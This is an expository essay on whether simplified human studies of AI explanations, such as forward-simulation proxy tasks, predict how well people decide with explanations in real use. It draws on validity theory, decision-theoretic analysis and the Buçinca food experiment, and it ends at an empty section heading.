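# Whether simplified human studies of AI explanations remain valid

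## The three levels of evaluation and what validity means

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers test its many explanation methods in roughly three ways. They compute a score with a formula, give ordinary people a simplified task such as guessing the model's output, or study the intended users at their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A simplified human study costs much less than a trial with doctors and, unlike a formula, involves somebody reading the explanation. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about how much they can learn from such studies about the decisions people make once an explanation is in use.

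### What an explanation is, and why its quality is hard to measure

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) open *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts flu. Next to the prediction, the doctor sees a short list of symptoms from the patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor knows nothing about how the model works internally, but can compare the list with their medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

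A list like this is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. This one comes from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced; SHAP is another well-known method. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, runs the model on every copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to the input x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by counting its non-zero coefficients. A computer can calculate both terms, but neither measures whether the list helps the doctor do anything better.

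Whether an explanation is correct is hard to determine, partly because researchers can't check it the way they can check a flu prediction against the patient's actual illness. As Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, no ground truth exists for what the correct explanation should be.

Judging an explanation by how it looks does not help much either. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These words are absurd reasons to classify a text as atheist, so anyone who rated explanations by how sensible they looked would have marked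 this one down, even though it described the model very well. Nauta and colleagues collect many warnings that a plausible explanation is not necessarily a correct one.

The quality of an explanation also depends on who is using it and for what purpose. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer hunting for a bug, who may insist on strict faithfulness to the model, and a layperson getting advice, who may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three evaluated them only with individual examples that looked convincing. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 44.1% of them named not knowing how to check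 an explanation's quality as a difficulty.

### The taxonomy of Doshi-Velez and Kim

The usual way of sorting these evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or encode every notion of fairness that matters in a loan decision, so people ask for reasons and inspect those instead. If a formula could capture everything the user cared about, the user could optimise it and would have much less use for explanations. A formula for explanation quality is therefore likely to miss some of what made the explanation necessary.

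When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their paper, researchers evaluated interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted the evaluation to match the claim, as it does elsewhere in machine learning, where an applied paper has to show success in its application and a paper on general methods has to show results across benchmarks. They distinguished three levels of evaluation.

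Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the people and the task it is meant for. For the flu model, doctors would diagnose patients with and without the list of symptoms. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this approach whenever a researcher has a concrete application in mind, and held that it gives strong evidence of success because it tests the system's actual objective. They also asked for a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans do the same task. Such studies require considerable time from experts, money to pay them, and careful experimental design.

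Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people, often non-experts, with a task simpler than the real one. Lay volunteers might see the symptom list and guess what the flu model will predict. Volunteers are cheaper than doctors and more plentiful. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level suitable when the target community is hard to reach, and most suitable for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure. An abstract task lets the experimenter hold the overall difficulty steady while varying the explanation. Their one requirement was that the simpler experiment should "maintain the essence of the target application".

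Functionally grounded evaluation scores an explanation by a formula, with no human participants. The researcher might count the symptoms on the list, or delete the top symptom from the record and measure how much the prediction changes. This costs almost nothing and needs no approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed it for methods too immature to test on people and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. But they thought it most appropriate when earlier work, such as human-grounded experiments, had already validated the class of models. Formulas have still become the default. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness and 11% reported user studies.

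### Three tasks for the middle level

Doshi-Velez and Kim said the key question for human-grounded work is how to judge an explanation without reference to the real goal. They suggested three tasks for doing this.

The simplest design is a binary forced choice, in which participants see two explanations and pick the one of higher quality. This is some progress over "you'll know it when you see it" because it produces a number, but Liao and colleagues object to studies that ask which explanation is "better" without saying what it should be better for.

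In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The experimenter grades their predictions against the model's output, not the truth. If the flu model misdiagnoses somebody, a participant who predicted that misdiagnosis is marked correct. The field came to rely on forward simulation, but the original description has a flaw that Hase and Bansal (2020) identified in *Evaluating Explainable AI*: many explanations reveal the output. LIME, as they used it, displays the predicted probability, so a participant only has to read it off.

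Hase and Bansal fixed this by separating the cases that come with explanations from the cases that participants must predict. Participants first studied examples of the model's behaviour without explanations and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal used the change between the two rounds to estimate what the explanations had added. They also balanced the test cases between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. Otherwise, a participant facing an accurate model could score well by answering the question correctly and ignoring the model.

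In counterfactual simulation, participants are given an input, the model's output and an explanation. In the original version, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a specified different output. Hase and Bansal changed this task too, giving participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output, because grading predictions scales better than asking participants to invent edits. Their version became the common one, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to explanations that language models write about their own answers.

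### The missing links between the levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim called it essential that the three levels inform each other, and did not present them as interchangeable. The needs of real tasks should determine which simplified tasks researchers use, and a good score on a formula should reflect good real-world performance. They listed the links between levels as open problems and proposed a way to find them.

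A large table could have a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, with each cell recording how well the method worked on the task. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia among American patients under 30. With enough cells filled, an algorithm could look for hidden factors behind the pattern. If Mᵢⱼ is the performance of method j on task i, matrix factorisation searches for a short list of numbers uᵢ for each task and vⱼ for each method, such that the product uᵢ · vⱼ is close to Mᵢⱼ. Film recommendation services do much the same with viewers and films. The numbers in uᵢ would describe what a task needs from an explanation, those in vⱼ would describe what a method supplies, and together they would predict which method to try on a task nobody had studied.

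Doshi-Velez and Kim also guessed what the factors might be. Tasks could differ in whether the user wants the reason for one decision or the general pattern, how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and which part of the problem is incomplete. On this account, preventing a medical error at the bedside resembles spotting abusive posts on social media, because both require a quick judgement about one case. Methods could differ in the units they use to explain (such as raw features or typical examples), how many units they show, and how they arrange them. Simplified experiments could then cheaply isolate these factors one at a time. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) later proposed working out the factors first, in a separate step that guides the algorithm's design.

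A laboratory task with a time limit can show which explanations people grasp fastest, but not whether speed is what matters at the bedside or whether guessing a model's output has much to do with treating a patient. Those facts would have to come from the table, and filling each cell requires an evaluation in a real application, the expense simplified studies are meant to avoid. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged this expense and left the table as a proposal.

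Although they had just listed how close a simplified task must be to the real one as an open problem, they closed by advising that a contribution aimed at a particular application be evaluated in that application "or on a human experiment with a closely-related task". The middle level therefore rested on the untested assumption that an explanation that does well on the simplified task will also do well on the real one. Five years later, Liao and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, wrote that the design of simplified tasks that capture an application's essential requirements "remains an open question". By then, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had reported an experiment in which results on a simulation task failed to predict results on a decision task.

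### Two ambiguities in the terms

The first confusion is over the word "proxy", which has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for their bottom level, subtitled "No humans, proxy tasks", where the proxy is a formula. Buçinca and colleagues use "proxy task" for something people do, namely predicting an AI's decision, and many later writers do the same. A warning about proxies may therefore concern either a formula, such as a sparsity score, or a task given to volunteers, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other. It is clearer to reserve "proxy task" for what participants do in place of the real task and to call a formula a functional metric.

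The meaning of "human-grounded" has drifted as well. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) list all three levels, then divide measures into two groups and call everything that relies on human subjects "human-grounded". *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps the same two groups and describes human-grounded evaluation as the gold standard. That description is easy to accept if the label covers trials with working professionals. Under the original definition, however, it would make the simplified study the gold standard, which Doshi-Velez and Kim never did.

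The second ambiguity concerns the border between the top two levels. Despite the heading "Real humans, real tasks", Doshi-Velez and Kim count an experiment as application-grounded when domain experts do a "simpler or partial task" that saves time and widens the pool of willing subjects. A study in which radiologists spend ten minutes on a few preselected scans would qualify because of who took part, even though the task leaves out much of their job. The participants don't have to be experts, either. Buçinca and colleagues had members of the public judge the fat content of meals, and they class this as application-grounded because such people are the intended users. The label alone is therefore little help in judging how far a study departs from real use, and readers have to check the participants and the task separately.

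### Construct, predictive and external validity

The complaint that simplified studies "lack validity" can mean several things, and social scientists have separate words for them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) begins with the construct, something researchers care about but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference relies on assumptions. A person's understanding of a model is a construct, and a forward-simulation score is one attempt to measure it.

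Baer and colleagues, for example, showed 200 participants charts of artificial time series, each highlighting the region on which a simulated AI had supposedly based its classification. For some groups, the researchers deliberately shifted the highlighting partly off target. Participants guessed whether the AI would answer "Class A" or "Class B". They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it, and their score was the share of test guesses that matched the AI's answers.

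Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. This score arguably captures understanding to some extent. The data were artificial, so participants had no background knowledge to use, and anyone who reliably beat chance had probably grasped something about the rule. But some participants predicted accurately and then described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. The researchers treat prediction as one ability that counts as evidence of understanding but doesn't capture all of it. Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree and has to be argued for.

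Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts a later outcome. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two ways of highlighting heart traces, and volunteers simulate the model better with the first. The score has predictive validity if doctors who get the first kind of highlighting also make better decisions. The forecast can be crude, since the hospital only needs it to rank the two designs correctly. But even to establish that, researchers need to measure both simulation scores and doctors' decisions across a range of explanations and check whether higher scores go with better decisions.

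A proxy that looks reasonable can fail this check badly. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that selected patients by predicted cost of care, assuming that cost reflects need. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, because unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

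Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, while some disciplines separate the two. Separating them is useful for explanations, because a simulation score could measure understanding rather well and still be a poor predictor of how well people make decisions, if good decisions depend mostly on something else.

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formulation, in which a causal relationship must hold across changes in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and lists short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity. If accurate highlighting improves simulation scores among volunteers, external validity concerns whether it would also improve the same scores among cardiologists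 reading real traces on a busy ward. Because the formulation includes changes of outcome, external validity partly overlaps with predictive validity, but the two can easily differ. Cardiologists might show the same gain in simulation as the volunteers and still diagnose no better than before.

Researchers who see a problem with simplified studies have proposed three responses. The first is to abandon these studies and evaluate explanations only with the tasks, data, users and metrics of the setting where people will use them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) sets this standard. The second is to measure how well results on a proxy task predict a downstream outcome, such as correct diagnoses or money lost to fraud, and to rely on the task only where they predict it well. The third is to keep running simplified studies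 but claim less for them, treating a forward-simulation result as a finding only about forward simulation, for the kinds of people and model in the experiment.

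## What theory says about understanding a model and deciding well with it

Predicting a model's output and making a good decision with the model's help are separate skills, and an explanation can improve one without the other. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. Its explanations help users learn its patterns well enough to predict the advice 95% of the time before they see it. But the explanations look equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong. When users make decisions with the advice in view, they have no reason to depart from it, so they follow it and get 80 cases right.

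Explanation B barely improves users' predictions, but it exposes the AI's error in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, perhaps by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant. It never makes correct advice look wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, users who know the advice is wrong can infer the right answer. They therefore reverse the advice in those 10 cases, follow it in the rest, and get 90 of the 100 cases right. B would rank above A in a decision task but below it in a forward-simulation study.

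If users follow the advice unless something makes them doubt it, they make 80 + c − f correct decisions, where c is the number of times they overturn bad advice and f the number of times they overturn good advice. The formula doesn't include their skill at prediction. Even a perfect version of A would leave them at 80, because they would predict each of the 20 wrong answers without realising it was wrong. B's lead depends on its precision, since 10 false alarms would bring its users back to 80 as well. B also counts against the weaker claim that an explanation must at least support forward simulation to be useful. Because the example is invented, it shows only that the definitions allow the rankings to reverse, not how often they do so in practice.

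### What users must already know

Whether an explanation can work like B depends heavily on what its users know about the task. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) analysed this with three functions: f gives the correct answer to each input, g is the model, and z is the model's error, so z(x) = 1 wherever f(x) and g(x) differ. They found 32 papers that tested explanations on people with quantitative measures, and sorted the measures of behaviour by which function a participant had to grasp. Forward simulation tests a participant's grasp of g, while a decision task tests their grasp of f, or of z if they are deciding whether to accept the model's advice.

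Chen and colleagues then proved two results about explanations that depend only on g, which include LIME and SHAP. When people can't see the advice, such an explanation can help them predict it. When they can see the advice, the explanation can't help them judge the right answer, or whether the model has made a mistake, more than the advice alone does, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. This is because an explanation derived from g contains no information about the right answer that g lacks.

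They illustrate this with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but doesn't understand any human language. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts texts containing this string in the sports category, so it gets better at predicting the model's output. But it doesn't know whether the string has anything to do with sport, so it can't catch the model's mistakes.

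A human reader can also judge whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because the defendant is well educated, a reader who believes that education lowers the risk has a reason to doubt the prediction. But such beliefs can also mislead. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helped a model to identify fakes. The fakes were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who overruled the model because "Chicago" looked like an irrelevant place name would often have been wrong.

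Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated AI. When they disguised the task so that participants' intuitions no longer applied, participants agreed with the AI more often. Participants also agreed more often when an explanation matched their intuitions. These results support the account of how people use explanations, although the researchers note that they do not directly test the theorems. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) likewise describes people detecting errors by contrasting their own correct intuition with what the explanation reveals about the model.

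The validity of a simplified study depends partly on what its participants already know. Developers debugging a model often know the right answers, so understanding the model better directly helps them understand its errors. Forward simulation is then close to the real goal. But if volunteers replace doctors in a study, they may learn to predict a diagnostic model as well as the doctors do, yet be unable to recognise a medically absurd reason. Explanation B would then work no better for them than A, so changing the participants could hide B's advantage even if the researchers kept the decision task.

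### Explanations as information for a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) propose valuing an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve decisions on a specified task. They draw on statistical decision theory, which defines what it means to choose well under uncertainty. An earlier version with the same title (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) gives the full definitions.

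A decision problem has a set of possible actions a, an uncertain state of the world s, a probability distribution over the states, and a scoring rule u(a, s) that gives the value of each action in each state. The decision-maker sees a signal V, which may include the features of the case, the AI's prediction and an explanation. In a medical example from Hullman and colleagues, the state is whether a patient has a disease and the action is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 0, an unnecessary biopsy scores −100, and leaving the patient alone scores −10. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of −100(1 − p), which is higher than −10 only when p is above 0.9.

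This scoring rule deducts the same 10 points for leaving a patient alone whether or not the patient is ill. A hospital more worried about missing disease would choose another rule and a lower threshold. An explanation that moved a doctor's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 would be useless under the first rule but might be useful under the second. Researchers who talk about "helping doctors" without giving the scoring rule have not defined what would count as help.

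To find out how much a task allows anyone to achieve, Hullman and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner. This reasoner knows the true joint distribution of signals and states, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Its average performance with signal V is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ].

For each value of the signal, the reasoner works out the expected score of every action and takes the action with the highest. The outer average is over all possible values of the signal. Without a signal, the reasoner must take the same action in every case, so its performance is R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The difference between R(V) and R(∅) is the value of the information in V.

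### Why the ideal reasoner gains nothing

Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z the explanation. If an explanation method uses only X and Ŷ to produce Z, then an ideal reasoner who has X and Ŷ can work out Z without help. Seeing Z doesn't alter the probabilities, so p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). The best action is therefore the same as before, and

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

Hullman and colleagues derive this from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one signal can be produced from another without knowing anything more about the state, it can't be worth more than the original, whatever the decision or scoring rule. Economists call the new signal a garbling of the original. The theorem applies to LIME even though LIME samples randomly, because the random draws have nothing to do with whether the patient is ill.

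The same argument applies to the prediction. The model computes Ŷ from X, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), and an ideal reasoner with the patient's record doesn't need the AI. It already knows the true probability of disease for every possible record, which is what the AI's developers were trying to approximate. The result therefore counts no more against explanations than against predictions, and it mostly shows how far any real user is from the ideal.

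Explanation B fits this account. If its users had no private information about the cases, an ideal reasoner would have caught the 10 errors from the input alone, so R(X) is at least 90 correct answers out of 100. The users needed B because they had failed to extract information that was already in the input.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom such an explanation could help. One has beliefs that differ from the correct probabilities by a random error. The explanation helps this reasoner when the error has a smaller variance working from the explanation (σ_z²) than working from the raw features (σₓ²). They argue that people who present explanations implicitly assume this. This assumption about human readers could easily be false for a crowded chart of feature scores.

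The other reasoner knows the probabilities but chooses erratically, for lack of time or concentration. This person can estimate the probability that the advice is right by comparing the features in the explanation with their own view of the case. They can then rely on the advice when that probability is high and on their own judgement when it is low. Someone who, like the alien, knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the truth can't do either. Hullman and colleagues conclude that such a person benefits only if the explanation includes direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest telling users how accurate the model has been in cases where it relied on a particular feature.

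Information theory also distinguishes ideal from limited reasoners. A person with a thousand bank transactions learns something useful from seeing the total, even though the data processing inequality holds that processing a signal can't add information about anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computing power, and on this measure computation can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the related idea that an observer with limited computing power does better to learn what types of object emerge in a complicated system and how they behave, whereas one with unlimited power could simulate the system exactly. Neither paper shows that LIME or SHAP helps people in this way, but both make it plausible that an explanation could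 help even if it only restates information people already have.

So we can't choose between A and B by calculation alone. Hullman notes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the task sets the upper limit on performance, and changing the explanation method doesn't change that limit. How close people get to it depends on their weaknesses, so somebody has to test the explanations on people who have those weaknesses.

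### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities, two of which researchers can estimate before they show the explanation to anyone.

The theoretic value of explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the ideal reasoner's gain from seeing the features of each case. The formula omits Z because Z adds nothing for this reasoner. The value measures how much useful information about individual cases an explanation could bring out.

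The potential complementary value is R(Yᴴ, X) − R(Yᴴ), where Yᴴ is the prediction a person makes unaided. It measures how much an ideal reasoner who already has the human predictions gains from also seeing the features X. That gain comes from information in the features that people have not already used. This assumes that whatever people know about a case eventually shows up in their predictions.

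The behavioural value is B − B₀, where B is the average score of real people who have the explanation and B₀ is their average score when they have everything except the explanation. Researchers estimate it with a controlled experiment. In the invented example, explanation A has a behavioural value of 0 and explanation B has one of 10 correct answers per hundred. If half of the right answers are "yes", someone who ignored the cases would get 50 per hundred right, so the theoretic value is at least 40.

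Hullman and colleagues calculated the first two quantities for house prices in Ames, Iowa. The features were the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the exterior material. Knowing them was worth 24.2% to the ideal reasoner, measured in mean absolute percentage error. Once the reasoner also had simulated human price estimates, the features were worth only 9%, because the estimates already contained much of the same information. The researchers generated these estimates with a linear formula fitted to real prices, so the figures illustrate the method but provide little evidence about actual house buyers.

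The behavioural value is negative if an explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than somebody who ignores the details of every case, and the explanation improves their decisions. A low theoretic value therefore does not rule out a benefit, but that benefit would come from correcting poor use of the basic odds, not from better judgement of individual cases.

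### What a null result can mean

Suppose that doctors are scored by how many of 100 scans they classify correctly, that 95 of the scans are healthy, and that the scans contain so little usable information that even an ideal reasoner would get only 96 right. A doctor who calls every scan healthy gets 95. If explanations make no difference in this study, the researchers have learned almost nothing about the explanations, because even the best possible use of the scans would add only one correct answer to that score. The same would be true if the participants were cardiologists on a working ward, since a realistic setting does not create room for improvement. The amount of room matters as much in a trial where explanations fail to help fraud analysts as in one with online volunteers.

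Expertise can even reduce how much an AI can help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information a person already has. An AI can be useful to novices but have a marginal value close to zero for an expert who has noticed the same things. A null result among specialists might therefore reflect what they already knew, and a positive result among volunteers might disappear when specialists do the task.

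For this reason, Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends that researchers first check that the theoretic value is high, then that the potential complementary value is high, and only then run an experiment. Afterwards they should compare the behavioural value with both figures and see how far people with the explanation still fall short of the ideal reasoner. If a large gap remains, useful information has gone unused despite the explanation, and a disappointing result does count against the explanation's design or the users' training.

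The meaning of a poor result depends on how much room people had to improve. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 5,524 people's judgements about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and the people's own judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they missed most of what they could have gained.

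Guo, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the calculation could forecast which AI would help people more. They asked 421 participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two of the six features shown had disguised names and scales, so participants could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. They calculated that the first AI could add more than twice as much as the second to what people already knew.

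The first AI did help more, but only slightly, reducing participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points across all the explanation conditions, against 5.96 for the other AI. The type of explanation made a larger difference. With the first AI, errors fell by 5.96 points without any explanation, 5.88 with ordinary SHAP scores, and 6.94 with a version that also highlighted the features where the AI could add to human estimates. The researchers built that version using earlier participants' guesses as well as the model. They deliberately constructed a task with complementary information and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It gives some reason to think the calculation points in the right direction, but very little to think it can predict the size of a benefit.

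The calculation itself can also go wrong, because researchers have to estimate the joint distribution from a finite set of cases. If every X-ray in the set is unique, a reasoner that has seen each one with its diagnosis appears to predict every diagnosis correctly, and R(X) comes out as perfect. Hullman and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar signals until the estimated decision rule works about as well on new cases. But if participants then see the original images, they may have information that the grouped version lacks, in which case the upper limit no longer applies to them. For images and long texts, researchers therefore have to choose between a trustworthy limit and showing participants the original material.

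A study can also fail to tell its participants what they need to know to decide well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed, and they see a confidence score without a clear statement of what it means. Those who also get explanations follow incorrect advice more often, so the researchers report overreliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline reject that conclusion because even an ideal reasoner could not have found the best choice from the information provided. Of 39 real studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, they judged that only 10 had given participants enough information in at least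 one condition.

This matters for measures of overreliance. Users of Explanation A follow wrong advice in 20 cases out of 100, and a researcher who counted those cases would report 20 instances of overreliance. Yet the users had no way to recognise which 20 to reject, and following the advice every time was the best policy given what they knew. The researcher could criticise the explanation by showing that a better one would have revealed which advice to reject, but criticising the users would require showing that they had overlooked something they could have used.

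### When the objective itself is wrong

All three values depend on a scoring rule, and one main reason to want explanations is that the rule may be wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation might lead a doctor to notice the omission and prescribe something that lowers cholesterol less but that the patient will take. That decision would score lower under a rule that measures only cholesterol control.

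A reader of Jessica Hullman's post illustrated this point with an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation reveals that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation, acting on values that the measure of regret leaves out. The explanation would lower their score on that measure, but the reader thought they should have it anyway. Another reader argued that radiologists who have to answer for their decisions may reasonably refuse to use a system they can't review. Explanations could therefore increase the use of AI without improving any single diagnosis.

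Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified, but added that vagueness in explainability research seldom comes from exploring such cases, and that researchers struggle to state clear goals even when a task is suitable for optimisation. In the 2025 paper, Hullman and colleagues also accept that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as which disruptive start-up to invest in, and they leave the role of explanations in such decisions to future work. When the scoring rule is uncertain, they recommend repeating the analysis under a range of rules. Guo, Wu and colleagues do this for all proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting their true beliefs.

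The reply is fair as a criticism of the field, but it only partly answers the objection. A range of rules covers uncertainty about how to weigh the listed outcomes, but not outcomes that nobody thought to list. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this kind of incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty for that reason. Researchers can bring some of this incompleteness within the framework by treating a possible flaw in the model as the uncertain state. Hullman describes an audit in which the auditor decides whether to flag a model without knowing whether its training data included toxic comments. An experimenter could similarly build some clinical systems that ignore adherence and test whether explanations help doctors identify them, though this would cover only flaws the experimenter had thought of.

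## Experiments that compare a proxy task with a decision task

According to decision theory, explanations can rank differently on a proxy task than on a decision task. Only experiments can show whether this happens with people. The most direct test is the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, which kept the meals, the AI and the explanations almost the same and changed what participants had to do.

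### The same meals in two tasks

The researchers used 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, participants saw an example-based explanation, which showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal the AI's mistakes. One set of examples showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and one ingredient list showed that it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

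In the proxy study, participants also saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of the 183 who passed screening questions such as what colour the sky is. In the decision study, a separately recruited group judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone, and 18 worked without the AI.

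| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who would prefer this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: the same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
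| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed examples, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when it showed ingredient lists. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.15 and 0.24 of a point. In the decision task, 68% also said the AI with ingredient lists had helped them more.

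Participants predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation, and their overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly. The explanations made a difference only when the AI was wrong, and people then corrected it clearly more often with the examples. Yet they preferred and trusted the AI more when it gave the other kind of explanation.

### Forced attention

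Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much attention each task demands. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis. To predict the AI's answer, they must study the explanation to learn how the AI assesses the meal, but when they judge the meal themselves, they can glance at the recommendation and accept it. A proxy task may therefore give explanations a level of attention that they rarely get in use.

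The amount of thinking each task required could account for both sets of ratings. Participants in the proxy study found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding, and 61% said the lists had required more thinking. Since they had to do that thinking, they preferred the explanation that made it easier. Participants in the decision study could answer without thinking the explanations through. The researchers suspect that people found the lists too tiring to check and relied on the AI's recommendation instead, which would explain why they corrected fewer of its mistakes. They add that the AI with ingredient lists may have seemed more competent because its explanations took more thought.

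A third study, with 11 people, also supported this account. The participants, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory while saying their thoughts aloud. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision study. Instead, eight of the 11 preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand, much as in the proxy study. Talking through each decision probably made people pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped. If so, their ratings depended on how much attention they paid to the explanations, rather than on which task they were given.

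This is suggestive evidence at best, because the students differed from the online workers in other ways besides talking during the task, and the researchers had no comparison group doing it silently in the same room. Participants also said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when it showed them examples. If close attention to examples exposes mistakes, they should have agreed less often. The online studies did not record reading time or any other direct measure of attention, so the mechanism remains a plausible guess about why the ratings changed.

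The two online studies also differed in other ways. Only proxy participants saw the true fat content, only decision participants saw explanations that stated the AI's recommendation, and the pay was $2 in one and $5 in the other. Any of these differences might have affected how much people liked the AI.

### How far the food study reaches

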